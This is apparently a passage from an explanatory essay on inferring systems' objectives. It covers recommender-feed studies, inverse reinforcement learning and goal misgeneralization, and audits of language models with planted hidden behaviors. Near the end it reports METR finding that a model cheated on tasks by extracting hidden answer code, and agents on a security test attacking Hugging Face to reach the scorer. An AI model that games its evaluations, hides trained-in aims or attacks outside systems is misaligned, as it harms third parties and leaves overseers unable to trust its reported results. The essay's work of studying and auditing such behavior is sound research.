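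The reflective side can respond by not opening the app at all, so longer-term measures should be a better proxy for what people want than the length of a visit. Milli and colleagues mention a proposed recommender that learns from when users return. This helps only if users notice that their visits waste their time and can stop themselves from opening the app. People who scroll out of habit may not be able to do either.

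Platforms can also ask users what they want and use the answers, as X does with its large negative weight for "not interested". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* welcomed a similar weight in the 2023 formula because it let people improve their feeds by teaching the system what they didn't want. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) announces tools that let Facebook users describe in words what they want to see more or less of. Meta says its ranking will combine these requests with what it infers from likes, comments and viewing, but doesn't say which will count for more when they disagree.

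### Extreme recommendations on YouTube

YouTube has been the main test case for the claim that recommenders lead people to extreme material. Earlier researchers had used bots that only followed the recommendations, and found that the recommendations leaned to one side politically. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, objected that this doesn't show the recommender's effect, which is the difference between what people watch and what they would have watched without it.

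The researchers chose 125 viewing histories from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans, covering October 2021 to December 2022. Thirty-two came from people who watched almost only centrist news and 93 from people with a far-right news diet, a group that made up about 1% of the histories in the full sample. For each history, four bots first watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed recommendations, with one taking the top video in the sidebar, one a random video from the sidebar and one a random video from the homepage.

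The bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the bots that copied real people. The gap was small for centrists and widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. The bots that followed recommendations also showed no sign of being led to steadily more extreme videos over the 60 steps.

In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations nearly disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 of these videos, whether the bot had watched 30 or 120 videos before switching. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially for bots with a long history.

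These results count against the claim that YouTube was radicalizing its users, at least after it changed its system in 2019. They count less against the engagement explanation, which never implied that moderate viewers should get extreme videos. The results for heavy far-right viewers are harder to explain, because one might expect a system optimized for viewing time to recommend exactly what they already watch. Perhaps it recommends a mix because even these viewers watch plenty of other things, or perhaps YouTube's 2019 changes keep it from recommending some videos they would watch. Knowing the objective isn't enough to decide between these explanations.

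Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat the copied histories as what users prefer, but those users were already seeing YouTube's recommendations, and some may have found their favorite channels that way years earlier. The experiment also could show only what YouTube offers to someone with a given history, not how those offers affect a person, because bots have no opinions to change.

### Changed attitudes

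Guess and colleagues found that after three months, a chronological feed had made no significant difference to how polarized people were on political issues, how they felt about the other party, or how much they knew about politics. This seems to suggest that ranking has little effect on attitudes.

Two later experiments on X complicate this. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension that reordered people's feeds without X's help. During the 2024 US election campaign, 1,256 volunteers used it for ten days. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and the extension moved these posts up for some people and down for others. On a 100-point scale, those who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer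 toward the other party than a comparison group did, and those who saw more felt about two points colder.

So the order of posts can affect how people feel about their opponents. The experiment didn't test X's own ranking, since both groups started from it. Its result fits well with Milli and colleagues' finding that Twitter's ranking favored hostile posts, but the two studies used different measures in different years, so one can't simply multiply their effects.

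In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users of X to its ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Nearly 5,000 users took part, according to Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026). People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more and moved toward more conservative positions, for instance on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. People who switched the other way showed no comparable change. Neither switch significantly affected which party people supported or how they felt about the other side.

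Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed introduced users to conservative activists, and some users followed them and kept seeing their posts after the ranking was turned off. This could also help explain the result from Facebook and Instagram, where Guess and colleagues turned off the ranking for people who had used it for years. By then, it might already have influenced whom they followed and what they thought.

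The aim of engagement predicts the increase in use but not the direction of the political change. It would have been just as consistent with a shift to the left if left-wing posts had attracted more reactions. Explaining the direction requires knowing who was posting and reacting on X in 2023 and how the company ranked posts.

### How a system could gain by changing its users

A recommender optimized only for engagement with the next post isn't rewarded for changing its users, though it may change them as a side effect. One trained to raise engagement over weeks or months can be rewarded for changing them, because what it shows today affects what they click on later.

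In an invented example, a user clicks on half the cat videos they see and 30% of the political ones. After seeing 20 political videos, they become interested in politics and click on 70% of the political videos that follow. A system that always shows the video most likely to be clicked will show only cat videos, and gets 50 clicks from 100 videos. A system that plans ahead can show only political videos and get 20 × 0.3 + 80 × 0.7 = 62 clicks. Over 40 videos, both systems get 20 clicks, so changing the user's interests gains clicks only over more than 40 videos.

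In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model on records of past behavior to predict, before anyone used a new recommender, how it would change users' preferences. They compared the predicted changes with those under a recommender considered safe, and penalized the new one for large departures. In simulations, systems trained for long-run engagement changed users' preferences in ways that made them easier to engage. Systems with the penalty largely avoided this and still got users to engage.

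The users were simulated too, so the study shows that such behavior can increase engagement, but not that any real platform does it. Choosing a safe recommender is also a value judgment, because preferences change under any feed, including a chronological one. One could test a real system for this behavior by measuring how well the goal of changing users predicts its recommendations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest applying their measure of goal-directedness to recommenders.

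X's published score looks like the short-sighted kind because it covers one viewer's reactions to one post, but it includes four points for a predicted follow, and a follow changes what the user sees from then on. The company may also choose its weights by testing which ones raise use over several weeks. Weights that change users in profitable ways could then survive the tests even though no part of the software plans to change anyone, just as natural selection can favor a trait that no organism wants.

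### Whether demand explains the feed better

On a rival account, the ranking has much less influence because people seek out what they like, creators make more of whatever does well, and the recommender mostly passes it along. In an example from *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015), someone buying winter gloves on Amazon clicks on a recommended hat. The click is counted as the recommender's effect, but the shopper may have been about to search for a hat anyway. Earlier estimates based on such clicks attributed roughly 10% to 30% of a site's activity to recommenders, which is probably too much.

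The YouTube experiment supports this account, since people's own choices were more partisan than the recommendations. Milli and colleagues also cite studies in which people often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. For the most extreme viewing, demand seems to explain more than the recommender does.

It explains less about the mix of posts in an ordinary feed. Milli and colleagues compared two feeds for the same person at the same moment, so the person's interests and what people had posted were the same for both. The ranked feed was angrier, so something about the ranking must have caused the difference. Part of the difference may have come from posts by accounts the person didn't follow, but the ranking system chose those too.

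The engagement account and its rival make different predictions only if what people want can differ from what they click on. A defender of the rival account could reply that people's reactions show what they really want, whatever they say in a survey. But then a system that maximizes reactions would give people what they want by definition, and the two accounts would barely differ. When researchers have asked people directly, as Milli and colleagues did, the answers have supported the engagement account for political posts. Surveys have their own bias, though, since people may not like to admit that they enjoy insults.

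Creators also adapt to the ranking, so their behavior is not an independent explanation. Social Media Today's article reporting X's August weights advised brands to find out what their audiences are likely to reply to and share. Some of X's newer rules respond to this kind of adaptation. If Mick is right about the labels for posts that fish for replies, X had found that people were producing replies for the points, and changed the score to stop rewarding them. As in a market, each side's best choice depends on what the other does, and the weights alone don't determine where the system will settle.

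This adaptation is also hard to measure. The feed experiments changed the feeds of only a small share of users, so creators had no reason to post differently. If hostile posts are common partly because ranked feeds have rewarded them for years, they would appear in the chronological feed too, and comparing the two would underestimate the effect of ranking. Measuring the full effect would require changing the ranking for a whole community and waiting for its creators to adjust.

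## Why behavior alone does not identify an objective

The rules of chess define winning, and X has published the weights in its feed's score, but nobody has written down the objective of a mouse or a driver, so an observer has to infer it from behavior. In machine learning, this is called inverse reinforcement learning. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. It resembles revealed preference in economics, but it usually deals with sequences of actions, where one step affects which rewards come later. MacDermott and colleagues point out that it tries to infer which goal a system has, whereas they measure how far a system pursues a goal.

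Biologists have used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an objective from behavior, to study animals, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024). Engineers use it for tasks such as driving, where it is hard to write down how much each consideration should count. They may not need the correct objective if they only want to copy an expert. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) describes a program that performs nearly as well as an expert by the expert's own standard, although it may never find out what that standard is. Explaining the expert's behavior would require identifying the standard.

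### Many rewards, one policy

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. There are a great many, a problem they called degeneracy. One is always the reward function that is zero everywhere, since all policies earn the same reward under it and are therefore all optimal.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms its alternatives by the largest margin. This excludes the zero reward, but it assumes that the system's preferences are as strong as its behavior could support. Someone who always takes the left-hand aisle in a supermarket may have no preference between the aisles.

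Excluding the zero reward still leaves very different rewards that fit the behavior equally well. Suppose a robot can reach its charger in one step over gravel or in two steps over a bridge. It multiplies a reward's value by 0.9 for each step of delay, so 10 points one step from now are worth 9. The table gives two reward functions for the robot.

| Step | Original reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
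| Over the gravel to the charger | 8 | 8 |
| Onto the bridge | 0 | 9 |
| From the bridge to the charger | 10 | 0 |
| Waiting on the bridge | 0 | −1 |
| Back from the bridge to the start | 0 | −10 |

With the original rewards, the bridge route is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the robot chooses it over the gravel. With the altered rewards in the right-hand column, the route is worth 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9, so the robot makes the same choice. The altered rewards favor stepping onto a bridge and give the robot nothing for charging after it has crossed one. Watching the robot for longer would not show which column is correct.

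The recipe for such changes is potential shaping. One attaches any number Φ to each state and sets

*R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where *s*′ is the state that follows and γ is the discount factor. Here Φ is 10 on the bridge and 0 elsewhere. Along any route, each addition cancels a later subtraction, except for the Φ of the starting point, which is the same for every route. Shaping therefore leaves the order of all policies unchanged, from best to worst.

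Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that only two other kinds of change do this in a given environment: multiplying every reward by the same positive number, and moving reward between an action's possible results without changing the action's average reward.

### What different kinds of data can settle

Some records of behavior reveal more about a system's objective than others. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) asked what would stay uncertain about the objective if an observer had unlimited data from one environment and knew exactly how the system makes its choices.

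| Data | What they settle |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Which actions are best |
| How often a noisy chooser takes each action | The order of all policies |
| Noisy comparisons between stretches of behavior | The reward for every possible step |
| Error-free comparisons between the same stretches | The order of the rewards and which are zero, and in some environments nothing more |

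A chooser who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who doesn't, because the mistakes can show the size of her preferences as well as their order. If a customer always orders soup, we don't know her second choice. Suppose instead that she orders soup 70% of the time, salad 25% and pie 5%, and that her chance of choosing a dish is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. Soup is then worth ln(70/25) ≈ 1.03 more than salad, and salad is worth ln(25/5) ≈ 1.61 more than pie.

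The strength of preferences matters whenever there is risk. A chess player who ranks a win above a draw and a draw above a loss may choose a risky move or a quiet one, depending on how much a draw is worth to her. But an observer can infer the strength of preferences from a chooser's mistakes only by knowing what kind of mistakes the chooser makes, and Skalse and colleagues warn that their results for noisy comparisons depend heavily on the exact form of the noise.

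### Differences that matter when conditions change

Whether an ambiguity about the objective is harmless depends on what we want to predict. Not knowing the customer's second choice doesn't matter until the soup runs out. The ambiguity from reward shaping is safer, because the shaping terms also cancel along every route in a new environment, as long as the discount factor stays the same.

Two objectives that divide reward differently among an action's possible results can produce the same behavior until the odds of those results change. For example, two birds dig in a spot where they find a worm half the time and a beetle the other half. The first bird values worms at 6 and beetles at 4, and the second values worms at 10 and beetles at 0. Digging is worth 5 on average to both, so both dig rather than eat berries worth 3. Then a drought reduces the chance of finding a worm to one in ten, and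 the other digs find beetles. Digging is now worth 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.2 to the first bird, which keeps digging, but only 1 to the second, which switches to berries.

Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the odds of an action's results change, a reward function that fitted all the earlier choices can give that action any average value in the new environment. The proof requires rewards to depend on results. One could avoid the problem by assuming that the bird gets a fixed reward for digging, whatever it finds, but that is implausible for a hungry bird.

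Watching the bird through the drought would show how much it values a worm and a beetle. Its behavior before the drought showed only that the two values average 5. If its choices during the drought show that digging is worth 4.2, only 6 and 4 fit both facts. A different kind of data from the old environment would probably help less, because most kinds leave similar ambiguities. When behavior fits two objectives, the best evidence usually comes from a situation in which they would lead to different actions. This also applies to a trained network whose goal may have matched the intended one only during training.

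### When the observer doesn't know how rational the system is

So far the observer has known how the system turns its rewards into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. Their argument runs:

1. A policy is the product of a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of a person's rationality, biases and mistakes.
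2. Observation reveals the policy at most.
3. For every reward function, some planner turns it into the observed policy. A planner that ignores its reward function and always produces that policy will do.
4. So the policy alone doesn't rule out any reward function.
5. The simplest pairs that fit the policy include absurd ones, and every sensible pair has a reversed twin that is about as simple.
6. So a preference for simple pairs doesn't single out the sensible one, and the observer needs an assumption that observation can't supply.

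Someone who plays chess well may want to win and be good at it, or may want to lose and be as bad as possible at losing. The best move for winning is the worst move for losing, so a perfect maximizer of *R* and a perfect minimizer of −*R* make the same moves. The player may also want nothing and simply move this way, or want to make exactly the moves he makes, which is the triviality problem again.

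The fifth premise is surprising because a preference for simplicity usually rules out absurd theories. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward function, by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Suppose the simplest pair takes 10,000 bits. One short extra instruction applies the planner to the reward function to produce the policy, and another turns that policy into the pair "wants nothing and always does this". If each instruction takes 50 bits, this absurd pair takes at most 10,100 bits.

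They also argue that a sensible pair is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how bad they are. In one experiment, for example, people's bids for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A sensible pair must specify how strong this effect is and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim that sensible pairs are longer as a conjecture, but their argument depends on it. Showing that the absurd pairs are nearly the simplest isn't enough, because in the usual version of this prior each extra bit halves a theory's probability, so a pair 100 bits longer than another is 2^100 times less probable.

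The reversed twin is harder to rule out because there seems to be no reason for its description to be longer. "Pick the lowest" is as short as "pick the highest", and a list of costs is as short as a list of benefits.

### Ruling out the reversed twin

Observing a player in more varied environments doesn't rule out the twin explanation, that he wants to lose and always does the opposite of what he should, because such a player would keep winning in every tournament. The twin makes the same predictions as the original explanation everywhere, so choosing the wrong one doesn't affect forecasts. The choice matters to anyone who wants to help the player or cure his supposed irrationality, because if the twin were true, the cure would make him start losing on purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier result that if an assistant can't narrow down a person's reward function, then whatever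 it does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half of the largest possible.

Explanation by objective defines a system's objective as whatever its behavior brings about, so two systems that behave identically have the same objective by definition. This works well for a thermostat, which has no wishes that could conflict with its behavior. But it misdescribes a man who smokes every day and wants to stop, because his behavior does not reflect that wish.

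For people, the assumptions have to come from somewhere else. Psychologists know a good deal about particular biases, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite work in which Owain Evans and colleagues infer people's preferences together with specific biases, such as a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. An observer can also start with beliefs about which reward functions are likely. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) combine such beliefs with an expert's actions to calculate a probability for each reward function, instead of picking one. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data, starting from the assumption that people are roughly rational, and reported serious practical difficulties.

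None of this refutes Armstrong and Mindermann, who conclude that the observer should look for a minimal set of assumptions. Their result does not show that the assumptions are arbitrary. For example, a smoker's statement that he wants to stop is evidence about his goals, although using it requires some trust in what he says.

### How accurate the assumptions have to be

Most methods for inferring preferences from behavior assume that people choose the best option with occasional random errors. If a smoker smokes on 19 days out of 20, random errors can't explain it, because someone who prefers not to smoke and slips at random would smoke on fewer than half of the days. Under this assumption, the data imply that he prefers to smoke, and more days of the same behavior only strengthen that inference.

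Smaller errors can mislead too. Suppose a bank offers a woman $900 now if she repays $990 in a year, and she values a dollar next year at 92 cents today. To her, the loan is worth 900 − 0.92 × 990, or about −$11, so she turns it down. An observer who thinks she values next year's dollar at 90 cents calculates that the loan is worth +$9 to her. The observer then has to explain her refusal by a different goal, perhaps avoiding debt, when she is only slightly more patient than the observer assumed.

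Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied how large such errors can get. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when the functions rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. Under any of the standard models of behavior, an observer who is even slightly wrong about the discount factor, or about how likely each action is to lead to each result, cannot guarantee an error below 0.5.

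By contrast, a wrong estimate of how noisy the choices are changes the scale of the inferred rewards in the standard noisy models, but not their order. An observer who thinks the customer's choices are half as noisy as they are will infer rewards half as large.

These are worst-case results, so a single awkward reward function is enough to break a guarantee. The discount factor does the most harm when large gains and losses nearly cancel, as in the loan. Skalse and Abate suggest that one might restore some guarantees by considering only plausible reward functions, such as simple ones, as long as the true reward function is among them.

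They also proved that small errors in the record of behavior can produce large errors in the inferred reward. These errors may still have little effect on prediction. If someone chooses tea over coffee 50.5% of the time, a slightly inaccurate record could reverse her apparent preference but would hardly change the forecast of her next drink. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behavior led to large errors in the inferred reward, and better models led to smaller ones.

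### How people infer goals

People routinely judge each other's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. The impossibility result applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone.

In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum tested one candidate, the assumption that others act more or less rationally. Their model computes how a roughly rational agent would move toward each possible goal, then uses Bayes' rule to infer which goal best accounts for the observed movements. Suppose a figure would turn left 90% of the time if it were heading for door A and 30% of the time if it were heading for door B. If both doors were equally likely at first, a left turn raises the probability of door A to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%.

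In three experiments, people watched animated figures move through simple mazes and judged what the figures' goals were. The model's answers closely matched theirs, but no single definition of a goal fitted people's judgments best in every task. In some tasks people seemed to allow for a figure changing its goal, and in others for a stop on the way. The mazes made the problem much easier than it is in life, because observers could see the walls and the possible goals. The match also shows only that people reason *as if* they were inverting a plan, not whether their answers are right when the agent isn't rational.

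People do not always agree on how to interpret behavior, however. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research from 1984 in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. They also mention a study of a famous puzzle about gambles, in which people disagreed about which choice was rational and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

A more basic mistake is to see a purpose where there is none. In *Professional Physical Scientists Display Tenacious Teleological Tendencies*, Deborah Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston (2013) asked physical scientists at leading American universities to judge explanations such as "trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". Scientists who had to answer quickly accepted more of these unwarranted explanations than those who could take their time. They still judged the control statements accurately,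 so haste hadn't just made them careless. Overall, scientists accepted fewer such explanations than students or other adults, but no fewer than scholars in the humanities. Long education seems to reduce the mistake, with no obvious further benefit from training in science.

It is a mistake to say that trees produce oxygen in order to supply animals, because no process would have made trees produce less of it if animals hadn't needed it. The mistake is tempting because trees do produce oxygen, animals do need it, and the supposed goal fits the behavior perfectly.

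## When training leaves a system's objective unknown

People who train an AI system usually know its reward function, because they wrote it, but the reward function doesn't determine what the system ends up pursuing. Training strengthens whatever behavior earns reward in the situations it covers. If two goals lead to the same behavior in all of those situations, they earn the same reward, and the system may come out of training with either.

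### An agent that ran past the coin

The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Only the coin earned points, 10 for reaching it, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

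They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that in new conditions an agent keeps its skills but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. An agent that gets stuck or dies in the new levels has lost its skills, which is a different problem. The reward described exactly what the researchers wanted, and the agent did poorly by that standard in the new levels, so the failure wasn't due to a badly written reward.

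Counting coins can hide the problem, because an agent running to the right will hit many of them by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a retrained agent that got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the difference may come only from the retrained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco's team similarly calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often, so the coin may have influenced it a little.

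More varied training helps if it separates the intended goal from the features that usually accompany it. The original levels differed widely in layout, but the coin was at the end of all of them. Placing it randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected them wherever they were. A few exceptions aren't always enough, though. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze game with cheese near the top right corner, and it kept using the corner as its guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region around it.

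### Which goal the agent had learned

The agent's behavior in CoinRun fits both the goal of running to the right and the goal of reaching the wall at the end. To distinguish between them, the researchers made the wall permeable. Each of the 114 times the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right.

The agent has two parts, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates the reward still to come. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was touching the wall, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference to it. Someone who had examined only the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall, because the actor and the critic fit different goals, neither of which is reaching the coin.

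In another game, the agent earned reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys by two to one during training, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it even tried to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was already carrying. The researchers describe its objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. That is a rather awkward goal, and it may be better to say that the agent had learned some key-collecting habits.

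They also checked whether Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices could be used to detect a misplaced goal. They generated four kinds of route through a small grid and scored each under both descriptions. As before, a lower score means a better description.

| Route | Agent | Device |
|---|---|---|
| To the goal, in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 |
| To the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 |
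| Getting lost after the starting point has moved | 72 | 69 |
| To the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 |

The method correctly classifies the second route as goal-directed and the third as not. But it was only choosing among goals of the form "reach this square". Langosco's team concede that in larger environments it is hard to draw up a useful list of goals, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical.

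### A learned objective or a collection of habits

Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that training can produce a network that is itself an optimizer, one that searches for actions that score well on an objective of its own. They called this mesa-optimization. The learned objective may differ from the training reward, just as people tend to care more about things like food and love than about leaving descendants, which natural selection favored. Such a system could pursue the wrong objective with all its skill, including in situations its training never covered.

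AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that people are too quick to assume that a system trained on reward will want reward. In his view, reward is an event in training that strengthens whatever computations came just before it. If an agent moves right and then touches a coin, its tendency to move right gets stronger. This can happen without the agent representing the coin, the reward or any goal. Goals can still form this way, but the reward function is only a clue to what they are.

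The two accounts would predict different behavior if, for instance, an obstacle blocked the way right and the only detour began with a long walk to the left. An agent that searched for ways to get right should find the detour, while an agent with a habit of moving right and jumping over things would stay at the obstacle, unless its training had included detours. The CoinRun results don't show which account is correct. Langosco's team say that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization and that a goal can misgeneralize without it.

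Real networks may well combine goal pursuit with habit. Leela's chess network shows signs of looking ahead but also has a bias toward safe-looking moves. The distinction hardly matters for predicting a system in familiar conditions, because "it runs to the right" is an accurate prediction either way. It matters a great deal in unfamiliar conditions, because a habit stops serving its apparent goal once the usual steps no longer lead there.

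### A language model in a maze

A language model that is given a goal in words may not pursue only that goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested this with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that had to reach a goal square in grids of up to 15 by 15. The model could see the whole grid, so the researchers could compare each move with the best one. Its moves got worse as grids got larger and more cluttered, but rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference.

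Useless keys did affect the model's moves. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. Given two equally short routes, it took the one with a key on it about two thirds of the time. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress because of what it learned about games in training. If so, "reach the goal square" explains most of its moves well, and the association with keys explains some of the others.

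The researchers then trained small networks, called probes, to work out from the model's internal activity what was in each square of the grid. The best probes were right about 70% to 76% of the time, and they usually placed the model and its goal within about two squares of the truth. The decoded map was a rough version of the model's own. It gave the researchers a way to tell whether a bad move came from the model not pursuing the goal or from errors in its map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map.

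That is the kind of evidence one would want about Dennett's mouse when it runs toward the cat, but it is weaker than it looks. Some moves will match by chance, because in an open grid two of the four directions usually lead closer to any given square. The decoded map also accounted for slightly fewer of the model's moves overall than the real grid did (82.5% against 86.9%, averaged over grid sizes). It did better when the researchers allowed for several possible positions of the model and the goal, but this also makes it easier for a move to count as correct.

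Being able to read information from a network also doesn't show that the network uses it. The researchers altered the network's internal activity as though the model or the goal had moved. In these preliminary experiments, the model's choices changed only when they altered every layer at once. The network probably contains the map, but nobody has yet shown how the map guides the moves.

### Asking a model what it prefers

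Asking a system about its preferences would be a much easier way to learn its objective. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had large language models choose between many pairs of outcomes. A single utility function fitted the choices well, especially in larger models, and the researchers claimed that the models have coherent utilities. Critics objected that models' stated preferences shift with the wording of the question. GPT-3.5's budget choices also shifted with the wording.

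This matters even if the utility function fits. Suppose a model picks outcome X over outcome Y 90% of the time when X comes first in the question, but only 30% of the time when Y comes first. Averaged over both orders, it picks X 60% of the time, so a utility function fitted to the averages will show a mild preference for X. That function may also be consistent with the functions fitted to other pairs. But you could predict the model's answers better from the order of the options alone than from the utilities.

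Coherence is therefore only part of the claim. That claim would be better supported if utilities fitted to answers under one set of wordings also predicted answers under another, and better still if they predicted what the model does in tasks that don't ask about its preferences.

### Searching for an objective that somebody planted

A method for finding hidden objectives is hard to test on a model whose objective nobody knows. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues therefore proposed auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden objective and other teams try to discover it. People can't replay a game, because they already know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI investigator that can play the same game repeatedly.

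The investigator could talk to the model, search its training data and use tools to inspect its internal activity. Under realistic conditions, it identified the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The inspection tools and the training data search were key to identifying the goal. These rates may be too high, since Anthropic had developed the investigator on the same task.

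In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 behaviors in each of 56 models and trained the models not to confess. The behaviors include flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation, so some are closer to habits than to objectives. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was correct.

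| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A tool that alters internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Single text openings for the model to continue | about 35% |
| Many varied openings, written by another model | 58.0% |

With chat alone, the investigator found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. The best tool had the model continue a range of openings outside the usual chat format, where its output may include things it withholds when answering as an assistant. The benefit seems to have come from the variety of openings, since writing them one at a time didn't help.

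Internal tools did less well here than in Anthropic's game. On average, they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from example conversations. The usefulness of internal tools thus depends on how the model learned the behavior, and it is hard to know which method, if either, resembles the way objectives arise in ordinary training.

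A clean result from such an audit is weak evidence that a model has no hidden behavior. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behavior, and an auditor finds 58% of these behaviors without raising false alarms. After the auditor finds nothing, the chance that the model has one is still about 4.5%. A real auditor would probably do worse, because the investigator in this experiment knew there was something to find.

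### When the score depends on the aim

Measuring how capable a system is also requires an assumption about what it is trying to do. METR, which evaluates AI models, encountered this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup (METR, 2026). Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

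| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – |

An attempt in which the model cheated was a failure if its aim was to do the task as instructed, but often a success if its aim was a passing score. Neither way of counting shows whether the model could have solved the task honestly, because a model that has found a shortcut may never have tried. Excluding these attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, so that choice wasn't neutral.

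METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for someone who wants the work done. It didn't consider any of the three figures robust, and judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It also thinks that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If so, "it wants a high score" isn't a fixed fact about the model that one can establish once and apply everywhere. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. The evaluators say that this changed none of their conclusions.)

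### Inferring motives from written reasoning

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a computer security test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tried to establish why from the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked. It looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour and labeled every motive each one expressed.

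| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack in the test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them, and solutions or records for about 30.

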